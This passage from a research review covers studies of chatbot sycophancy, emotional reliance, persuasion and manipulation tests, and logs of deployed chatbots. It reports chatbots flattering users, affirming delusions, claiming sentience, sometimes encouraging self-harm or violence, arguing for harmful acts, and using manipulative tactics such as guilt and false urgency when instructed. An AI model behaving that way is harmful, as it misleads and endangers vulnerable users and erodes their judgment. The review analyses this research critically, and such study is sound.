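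Studies of companion chatbots seem more encouraging. Fang and colleagues cite several that found less loneliness after short-term use, including *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) by Julian De Freitas and colleagues. In one of its experiments, talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, people who used the chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each day's use.

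That finding is compatible with the British one, because a chatbot could relieve loneliness every evening without changing how users answer a questionnaire at the end of the month. Asking people how lonely they feel right after a pleasant chat measures that relief, while the monthly questionnaire comes closer to measuring whether their lives have become less lonely.

In a 2025 trial in *NEJM AI*, Michael Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot trained on therapy conversations written by experts. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to use it for four weeks or join a waiting list. Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group, with a large effect on depression (d of roughly 0.85 to 0.9).

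This trial had a group without the chatbot, but those people were on a waiting list and knew they weren't being treated. Some of the difference may therefore come from the hope and attention that any treatment brings. Comparing Therabot with a self-help course would be a harder test. The result also can't be transferred to ordinary chatbots, because Therabot's users had symptoms that could improve, staff monitored its messages, and it followed established therapeutic methods. Kirk and colleagues likewise limit their findings to general-purpose AI and exclude systems trained for therapy.

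The findings on personal conversations conflict more directly. Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence among people who had them, while Kirk and colleagues found 9 points more reliance among people who discussed emotional topics. Fang and colleagues' result is fragile, since it disappeared in the statistical model that accounted for repeated answers. The two measures also differ, because Kirk's reliance score includes wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice. Someone who spends a month discussing her marriage has more advice to act on than someone who discusses housing policy, so she may score higher even if she would not miss the chatbot.

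### Who was in the wrong?

The warmth trials varied how friendly a chatbot was. Other researchers have varied how readily a chatbot agrees with people about their own lives, which is closer to what most people mean by sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. The 2025 version of the paper describes two experiments in more detail. In the first, 804 people imagined they had written a post about a conflict. Reddit users had already judged the post's writer to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI's reply that either supported the writer or agreed with the Reddit users.

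On a scale from 1 to 7, participants who read the supportive reply rated themselves 2.0 points more in the right. They were also 1.5 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. People who talked to the sycophantic version felt 1.0 point more in the right and were 0.5 points less willing to make amends. These effects were smaller than in the first experiment, possibly because participants remembered the other person's side, which someone reading a stranger's post can't do. The sycophantic chatbot supported users about as often as commercial models do.

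Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They also trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. Developers who train on ratings like these will reward the behaviour that made people less willing to apologise.

Cheng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the chatbot's replies and found that sycophantic ones mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. The analysis was exploratory, but the result fits the idea that a chatbot can mislead by leaving things out.

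### Agreement compared with neutrality

The first experiment compared a reply that supported people with one that sided against them, so the difference combines any effect of being told one is right with any effect of being told one is wrong. If the critical reply caused most of the difference, an ordinary neutral chatbot would also leave people less willing to apologise than the critical reply did.

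Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots that agreed with users, stayed neutral or challenged them in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In the main trial, 1,364 Americans either used no AI or talked to one of these chatbots every other day for three weeks, on topics including relationships, careers and personal habits.

People whose chatbot agreed with them felt more certain of their views than people whose chatbot challenged them, but no more certain than people whose chatbot was neutral. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. This doesn't contradict Cheng's results, since blaming someone else is not quite the same as thinking oneself right.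 But the comparisons with neutral chatbots suggest that much of the effect on certainty depends on whether the comparison chatbot challenges the user.

Similarly, Batista and Griffiths attribute people's unearned confidence in their number puzzle experiment more to a lack of contrary evidence than to any falsehood. But the effect on political opinions may be different. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work in which one conversation with a sycophantic AI led people to hold more extreme views.

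In the three-week trial, participants with the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20), although they spent just as much time with other people. They also came closer to preferring the AI to friends and family as a source of advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues think that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by humans than by the AI. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and the smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. However, the researchers randomised only which chatbot people used, not the gap. Someone who is annoyed with her friends for another reason may also say that they don't understand her, and the analysis could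 not rule this out.

The effect on satisfaction is small, and the preregistration listed that outcome as exploratory, so another team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on that finding. People's preferences about where to get advice shifted early and the change persisted, while their feeling of being understood by the AI kept growing.

A shorter experiment supports the proposed explanation. Ibrahim's team had 592 people discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, then asked them to predict how a conversation about it with a friend, relative or partner would go. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood than those who used the neutral one (d = 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The researchers did not check whether these conversations happened, or whether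 they took as much effort as people expected.

### Saying goodbye and coming back

Nearly all of these results come from questionnaires. People may not know how attached they are, or may be embarrassed to admit it, so some researchers also observe how people behave.

At the end of the British trial, Kirk and colleagues let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Those participants reported more sadness about conversations ending than the others (66 points compared with 36), so saying goodbye seems to reflect some real attachment.

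Saying goodbye also reflects politeness. After a single conversation, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, which implies that roughly 28% of people did so with a model they had talked to once. Many people also said goodbye to the coldest model, and 16% of them felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. People may say goodbye out of affection, good manners or regret that a month of conversations went so poorly.

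Time spent is another measure of attachment, but it works badly when a study pays for a minimum number of minutes. The people who talked longest in the MIT trial used the chatbot with the lively voice, which may be partly because speech is slower than reading. Cheng's participants only predicted that they would return to the sycophantic chatbot. It would be more convincing to measure whether people open a chatbot again after the payments stop.

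Ibrahim's team came closer to testing a real choice. They had 500 people talk briefly with unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then asked which one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective.

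A preference formed in one short conversation may not last. In the British trial, the warm models' lead in engagement shrank by 62% between the first conversation and the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences from single conversations and so are likely to overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot after a month of use.

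## Tests that use judges or simulated users

The month-long trials of warm and agreeable chatbots needed hundreds or thousands of volunteers, and developers often replace a model before researchers can publish a trial of it. Developers want results before release, so they also run tests in which another model simulates the user, judges the responses or does both. One such test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, takes about ten minutes per model.

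Researchers also use simulated users for ethical reasons. No ethics board would let a chatbot make its best case for joining a terrorist group to a volunteer who might be persuaded. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a Reddit study that avoided such topics caused serious ethical concern, because the researchers had not told users about it.

### Judging the arguments

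In the simplest tests, a judge rates how good an argument is. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. After each six-turn debate, five people who did not know which side was the AI chose a winner and scored both sides on 11 qualities.

The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. It generally did better than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but matched them on most matters of substance, such as evidence and originality. The win rate doesn't show that either side was better, because its 95% interval includes 50%. The interval runs from about 41% to 61% if each debate counts once, and would run from about 47% to 56% even if all 500 ratings were independent.

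Winning over a judge is different from changing a listener's mind. A judge has to name a winner, but can do so without changing their own view. A committed monarchist, for example, can decide that the republican won because their case was better organised, and remain a monarchist. A judge has also heard both sides, whereas someone talking to a persuasive chatbot usually hears only one.

Belluzzo's team found that raters' own opinions tended to move towards the side they had picked. Some raters may have picked a side because it had already persuaded them, while others may have adjusted their opinion to fit their verdict. In the later British contest, which measured listeners' opinions directly, newer models beat elite debaters by 4.6 points. Comparing the two results is a poor way to measure progress, because the contests differed in their models, their rules and what they measured.

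Replacing the human raters with a model makes the test much cheaper, and it seems to work for this narrow task. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that some AI judges of debate speeches agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, although strong models gave lower scores. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), an AI judge comparing two arguments chose the same one as the human majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56% of the time.

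That comparison slightly favors the AI, because a majority's choices are more consistent than one person's and so easier to match. The paper's fairer check removes one person at a time and compares how well that person and the AI agree with the rest. The AI did at least as well as the removed person in 84% of these comparisons. The correlation between its choices and the share of people preferring each argument was 0.49. These results only cover which argument people think is better, not whether they changed their minds.

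### One model persuading another

Other tests replace the human listener with a model. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to talk a second model into donating money. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) uses a version with 250 attempts of up to ten rounds each and scores the con artist by the average donation, from $0 to $100. A companion test, MakeMeSay, measures how often one model gets another to say a codeword without the second model noticing.

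The second model has no money to lose, so its donation is evidence about people only if it is persuaded by roughly the same appeals as they are. Several teams have tested that assumption.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. The dataset had 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's opinion and one that had not. Eight models played the original poster and judged each reply. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18.

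Some of that error may come from the forum data, since a poster may never have read a reply that got no mark. But the models also made systematic errors. They gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, and they rated replies higher for staying close to the original post, while people preferred replies that brought in something new. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so averaging their judgments wouldn't fix these errors.

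*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people more closely. In the study, 391 people in the UK read three comments on each of three topics, such as universal basic income, and rated their views before and after. Six models then each imitated every participant, using that person's demographics, personality scores and starting opinion.

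Five of the six models showed no overall lean in either direction. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the models were given each person's starting opinion and people often kept theirs. When the models had to predict the starting opinion, all six failed. The models also changed opinion more often than people did, usually by a small step, whereas larger changes were more common among people.

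The models did not predict which comments people found convincing. The average rank correlation between a participant's ordering of the comments and the model's was close to zero, ranging from −0.04 to 0.02. People also disagreed with each other, so perhaps nobody could have predicted an individual's ranking well. Even so, a developer who uses a simulated listener to find the most persuasive message would be optimising it for the model rather than for people.

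*ToMAP* (2025) reports a more favourable figure. People read 100 conversations between models and inferred the simulated listener's final attitude, and their answers matched what the listener had reported with a kappa of 0.73. This confirms that the transcripts make sense, but it doesn't show whether a human listener would have ended up with the same attitude. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models reproduced the direction of several human effects but did not consistently reproduce their size, which matters because a safety threshold depends on size.

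### Counting attempts

The Attempt to Persuade Eval, by Kowal's team, measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether anyone is convinced. The model is told to argue for a statement, a second model plays a listener who disagrees, and a third records whether each message tries to persuade. The test covers 600 topics, from harmless facts to 100 statements in favour of acts such as torture and mass murder.

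GPT-4o tried to persuade on 59 of those 100 harmful topics, but it refused every time the researchers directly asked it to help with the same acts. Its safety training apparently covered helping someone commit a crime much better than persuading someone to commit one. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in around 30% of the harmful cases, while some other models refused nearly all of them. These models date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

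Counting a model's attempts to persuade is easier to defend than measuring changes in the beliefs of simulated users. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages that excluded obvious refusals, and the AI evaluator agreed with their majority label 84% of the time. The evaluator graded the strength of attempts very poorly, so the test records only whether a message contains one.

The simulated listener still affects the results, because the persuader responds to it. On the harmful topics, GPT-4o refused 28% of the time in the first round when another copy of GPT-4o played the listener, and 19% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

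### Trying and succeeding

Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation, by Akbulut and colleagues, measured attempts to manipulate people separately from success. Its nine experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 human participants in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investments and health supplements.

Both versions of the model had a covert goal, but the researchers told one to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive anyone. An AI judge then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of those from the other.

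The manipulative version of the model gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other version, but this made little difference to the participants. On public policy, both versions changed beliefs more than reading slanted cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions that people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing opinions or getting people to stake money. On health, it reversed more opinions than the other version. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, so testing it in only one domain would have given a wrong estimate of its effect in the others.

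Some tactics may backfire. Participants were less likely to move in the model's direction in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt mainly with people who are already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective regardless of its actual effect.

The team also generated conversations with simulated participants, and the model used manipulative tactics more often with them than with real people. Simulated users can therefore distort measurements of both how often a model tries to manipulate users and how well it succeeds.

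### Simulated users with delusions

Tests of emotional harm usually simulate a vulnerable user, such as a lonely person or someone losing touch with reality. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) describes a well-known example, Spiral-Bench, in which a model plays an open-minded, suggestible user for 20 turns, starting from prompts about subjects such as conspiracies, AI consciousness or mania. An AI judge scores the chatbot's replies for several kinds of behaviour. Every chatbot in the original test reinforced delusions to some extent.

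A simulated user is only as realistic as the model playing it. To make simulated users more realistic, *AI Psychosis* (2026) builds each one from a real person's Reddit posts. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) instead use 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o. For each message the person wrote, the tested model receives the conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. An AI judge then checks that reply for behaviour such as endorsing a delusion.

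The original chatbots showed delusional behaviour in 86% of their scored replies, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4. Most of that difference arose because the researchers deliberately picked stretches where the chatbot behaved badly, so almost any new set of replies would look better. GPT-4o itself scored only 50% when they reran it on the same conversations. Comparing GPT-5.4 with this rerun is fairer and still shows a large improvement. However, GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32%.

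Longer conversation histories made several behaviours worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. A test that starts each conversation afresh would not detect this increase, and the people most at risk tend to have very long conversations.

Unlike a simulation, a replayed transcript fixes the user's messages in advance and makes the tested model continue from another model's bad answers. A reply that might have calmed the person down therefore has no effect on what the user says next. Eighteen people are also too few to represent everyone who becomes deluded while using a chatbot. The AI judge agreed with human annotators on about 78% of messages, which is enough to compare models whose scores are far apart but not models whose scores differ by a few points.

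### Thresholds and rules

A developer needs a threshold to act on these results, meaning a level of risk at which it must add safeguards or hold back a model. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, and published early results from the experiments described above in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework graded models on persuasion, but the April 2025 revision dropped that category and left the problem to other policies, such as its rules on political campaigning.

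The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. According to Dementaviciute and colleagues (October 2026), providers of the most capable models commit to assessing this risk. The code is voluntary. The AI Act also contains a binding ban on manipulative techniques, but its test of significant harm is hard to apply to an unreleased model.

Companies and regulators can't assume that one persuasion test will substitute for another. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published automated tests and ran them on the same 15 models. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Across the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average rank correlation between tests was 0.25, and random noise is unlikely to explain the low correlation.

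Refusals explain part of the disagreement. The researchers scored a refusal as zero, as if the model had tried and failed. Suppose one model refuses to play the con artist in eight attempts out of ten and gets $50 in each of the other two, while another never refuses and gets $10 every time. Both average $10, but the first would be far better at the con if someone got past its refusals. Differences in refusals between tests lowered the agreement by only about a quarter, so most of the disagreement has other causes. One seems to be the kind of task, since tests of honest argument agreed moderately with each other, while tests of manipulation didn't agree with those tests or with each other.

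## Records of how people use deployed chatbots

Simulated users only approximate what people say to a chatbot, but the companies that run chatbots have records of real conversations. Nobody paid the people in these conversations to talk or gave them a topic, so the records show ordinary use in a way that experiments can't. But the records have no control group, and each one ends when the user closes the window.

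### How the Claude study rated conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could undermine a person's judgment. The team came from the University of Toronto and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call this potential to undermine judgment "disempowerment potential", and they looked for three kinds of it.

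A conversation has reality distortion potential if it could give the user false beliefs. It has value judgment distortion potential if the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or what matters, and action distortion potential if the user hands over acts or decisions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to an estranged brother.

An AI model rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind. The reality rating is mild if Claude fails to correct a mistaken statistic, moderate if it goes along with a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion about a government plot. The action rating is mild if a user asks "should I send this now?" and severe only if the user hands over many decisions in several parts of life.

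Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations rather than the conversations themselves.

To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations from users who had sent feedback to Anthropic. The rater used seven scales, three for the kinds of potential and four for conditions that might make matters worse: vulnerability, attachment, dependence and treating the AI as an authority. Opus gave the same rating as the person in 74% of the 350 comparisons and was within one level in 96%. Because there was only one human rater, the check can't show whether two people would have agreed. In a separate check, Haiku discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate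 or severe on at least one scale, so the published rates may be a little low.

### What 1 in 1,300 means

A rate of 1 in 1,300 works out as

1,000,000 / 1,300 ≈ 769 conversations per million.

The table gives the approximate rates for all three kinds, from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 769 |
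| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 476 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 167 |

Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe reality distortion potential. The number of people involved may be far smaller. The 769 such conversations in a million could come from 769 people who each had one, or from a few dozen who came back every day. The researchers can't tell which, because they didn't link conversations by the same user.

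The severe rates are also sensitive to small errors, because moderate cases are much more common. At 1 in 245, a million conversations contain about 4,100 moderate cases of reality distortion potential. If Opus wrongly rated another 400 moderate conversations as severe, more than half of the 769 severe ratings would be mistakes. A check on 50 conversations is far too small to rule this out, so "roughly one in a thousand" is a safer reading than the exact figures.

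The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% each for health and for society and culture. (Anthropic's summary shows somewhat higher figures, including 9.5% for relationships.) The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations. A chatbot that people use mainly for companionship would probably have a much higher overall rate than Claude, even if it answered every question the same way Claude does.

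### Potential and harm

Sharma and colleagues point out that a visit to the doctor also has disempowerment potential. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about her illness, but a good doctor leaves the patient better off. Similarly, someone who lets Claude word every message to his landlord may be happy with the results.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had been realized, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). Some users sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives and then came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgments.

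Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because a user who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude. This is reasonable, but they tuned the detectors for these signs on only a handful of examples, so false alarms could instead make the figures too high. Even in a clear case, the records don't show what the user would have done without Claude. A man who confronts his neighbours after Claude agrees that they are spying on him might have confronted them anyway.

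When Claude distorted reality, it usually validated what the user already believed and rarely invented something outright. Users typically asked for a verdict or a script and seldom pushed back, and Anthropic concludes that they gave up their judgment voluntarily and Claude went along with it. This conclusion follows partly from the definitions, because a conversation can get a severe rating for value judgments only if the user keeps deferring. If the user had argued back, the conversation would have been rated lower and left out of the severe group.

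### What users approved of

The researchers also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern was similar across topics, so harsher ratings from programmers can't explain it.

Approval was below average when users seemed to regret their actions, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. This makes sense because users who still believe a falsehood have no reason to complain.

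People choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them. In experiments by Cheng's team, participants preferred sycophantic replies, which is better evidence that validation itself leads to approval. Based on the Claude data, something similar seems to happen outside experiments.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether Anthropic's training would reward this behaviour. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and picked the answer that a standard reward model scored highest. Choosing answers this way barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model didn't score such replies as highly as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it didn't penalise them either.

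### How often people question an answer

The conversations in which Claude's users rarely pushed back were a small and unusual group. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines a broader set of conversations from two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people had shared publicly, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to have them recorded. From these, the paper selects 368,644 exchanges in which the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied to it.

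A language model sorted the users' replies. If the chatbot says an official notice gives Friday as the deadline for applications, "Where does it say that?" counts as checking and "The notice says Monday" counts as challenging. Carrying on without doing either counts as accepting.

Users checked or challenged the answer 28.7% of the time, but they did so much more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned at least about 71% of answers. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were almost three times as likely to be in that tenth as those that began with a writing task. This may be because users can tell at once that an answer is wrong when code fails, but have no similarly quick test for a flattering judgment of their marriage.

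The wording of an answer was a weak predictor of whether the user would question it. Users checked hedged answers only slightly more often.

Biswas and Lin also found that 31.9% of answers invoked an outside authority, such as research or experts, while only 1.3% included a web address, a ratio of about 24 to 1. Correcting for false matches among the appeals to authority lowers the ratio to about 16 to 1. The public records also omit some sources that users may have seen on screen. Even so, the gap fits the testimony account of influence, because a chatbot can sound well sourced without giving the reader a source to check.

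The other 71.3% of replies do not necessarily show gullibility, because someone who looked up the deadline in another window, found it correct and moved on counts as accepting. The share of answers that users questioned could also be too high, since people may share a conversation because the chatbot made a mistake. That share was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. One person reviewed a sample of the replies that the model had labelled as checking or challenging and agreed with about nine in ten labels, but nobody measured how many the model had missed.

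### A small group with most of the feeling

Phang and colleagues looked for emotional use of ChatGPT in the same report that describes OpenAI's month-long trial with MIT. They ran 25 automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as a user expressing affection or the chatbot using a pet name. They concentrated on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage more emotional use than typing. In a preliminary sample, most of the signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text.

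Starting in late 2024, OpenAI built up a group of heavy users by adding the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages each day. About 6,000 people in this group mainly used English. For most signs of emotional use, the majority of these people showed the sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth regularly used the chatbot emotionally, and a few people showed a given sign in more than half of their conversations.

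An average would hide the fact that a few users account for all the affection. If 10 users in 1,000 express affection in 60% of their conversations and the others never do, the average is 0.6%. A company that tracked only the average would see almost no sign of these users, and a journalist who interviewed only them would think that affection for ChatGPT was widespread.

Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users over time. Emotional signs mostly stayed level or declined, but they increased in a minority of users. The researchers say they can't tell whether the chatbot or something else in those users' lives caused the increase. The declines are also hard to interpret, because people entered the group on a day of unusually heavy use and many would have returned to their normal habits anyway.

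OpenAI surveyed 4,076 voice users in November 2024 and could match about 400 of them to their conversations. Classifiers found more emotional signs in the conversations of those who called ChatGPT a friend, so the classifiers seem to detect something real. Only a minority of users, even heavy ones, said they considered it a friend.

### Half a million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for all of ChatGPT's users, along with a description of new safeguards, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, about 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and another 0.15% showed signs of emotional dependence. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million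 weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people

for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the others. The categories overlap, so the three numbers can't be added together.

Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a smaller share than that of users. None of these figures can be compared directly with the rate of severe vulnerability in the Claude study, about 1 in 300, because that rate is a share of conversations.

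OpenAI calls its figures rough estimates, and with something this rare, even an excellent detector can produce an estimate that is far off. If 300 people in a million show signs of psychosis, and the detector finds them all but also wrongly flags 1 in 2,500 of everyone else, it adds about 400 false alarms. The company would then report 700 in a million, or 0.07%, when the true share was 0.03%. The estimate can also be too low, since people often use euphemisms for suicide that a detector may miss.

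We can't tell from the shares how many people ChatGPT harmed, because among 800 million people, some would have had psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts that week even without ChatGPT. But even if ChatGPT caused none of these crises, it replied to a very large number of people in crisis.

OpenAI also reported that its work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65% to 80% fewer chatbot replies that fell short of the company's own standards. This figure measures the chatbot's replies and doesn't show whether fewer users were in distress.

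### Logs from people who had delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines how such conversations unfold, which a weekly share cannot show. The researchers collected the chat logs, 391,562 messages in all, of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

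The team, which included a psychiatrist, drew up 28 labels for things that a user or chatbot might do, and had a Gemini model apply them to every message. On a test sample, the model's labels agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. The researchers also read every message that Gemini had flagged for violent or suicidal thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent, which shows how often a detector of rare events can be wrong.

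The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages and claimed or implied they were sentient in 21%. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to suggest it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in a long conversation may have been more likely to become romantic.

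After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. After users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in only 17% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 17% in one place and 33% in another.

The participants came to the researchers because something had gone wrong. Some belonged to a support group, and journalists had referred others. The team also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study therefore can't show how common delusional spirals are.

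It also can't show what sets them apart. One of the labels counts summarising what the user has just said as sycophancy, but chatbots also do that in healthy conversations. Without logs from similar people who never became deluded, nobody knows whether 70% is high. GPT-4o's prevalence is hard to interpret for the same reason, because it was ChatGPT's main model for much of the period and would probably dominate any collection of logs. Moore and colleagues say that the sample is not representative and that their labels cannot pick out delusional conversations.

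### When a company changes the model overnight

Comparing people who use different chatbots is unreliable because people choose which chatbot to use, so the groups may already differ. But a company sometimes replaces the model for millions of people at once. Those users didn't choose the change, so a researcher can treat it as a natural experiment, an event that changes what people receive regardless of who they are.

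OpenAI released a flattering update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Because the model changed and then changed back while its users stayed much the same, the episode is good evidence that a change in training altered how the model behaved.

The episode is poor evidence of how the flattery affected people. It lasted only a few days, and OpenAI hasn't published any measure of users' beliefs or moods before, during and after it. Publicity also changed how people used the model. After hearing about the flattery, some began giving it absurd plans to see whether it would praise them.

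A gradual release would have been more informative, because OpenAI could have given the update to randomly chosen users first and compared them with everyone else.

OpenAI says it ran a similar test before the release, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But the test measured whether users approved of the model, and a sycophantic model is good at winning approval.

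In the Claude study, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May, but the increase took place over several months, and the effect of a new model alone should appear almost at once. Personal topics also became more common, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the rates rose within those topics too.

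The mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed. For example, of 1,000 rated conversations, 50 might have disempowerment potential and 400 might be complaints about failed tasks. If a better model reduced the complaints to 100, the share with disempowerment potential would rise from 5% to about 7%, even though the number of such conversations was still 50. Sharma and colleagues list several such explanations and don't choose between them.

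OpenAI created another natural experiment in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some describing the change as losing a friend, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers the old model back. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still be several hundred thousand people, and the percentage understates the model's appeal to subscribers, because most users don't pay and so couldn't choose it.

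The protests showed that some people had become attached to one particular model, not just to having a chatbot. Other records also suggest this kind of attachment. In OpenAI's 2024 survey, heavy voice users reported slightly more distress than others at changes to ChatGPT's voice or personality, and several people in Moore's study had devised rituals to carry "their" chatbot from one conversation to the next.

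The protests couldn't show how many people felt this way, since those who didn't mind had no reason to post. They also couldn't show whether GPT-4o had been good or bad for the people who missed it, because people can grieve for something that helped them or something that crowded out their friends. To find out, researchers would have needed to measure users' moods and social lives before August and again some weeks later, and to compare GPT-4o's heavy users with people who relied just as heavily on a model that stayed available. Restoring the model made that comparison harder, because the people who missed it most could pay to get it back.

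## Surveys, clinical case reports and court cases

Surveys can also reach the users who had no reason to protest when OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

### How many people turn to a chatbot

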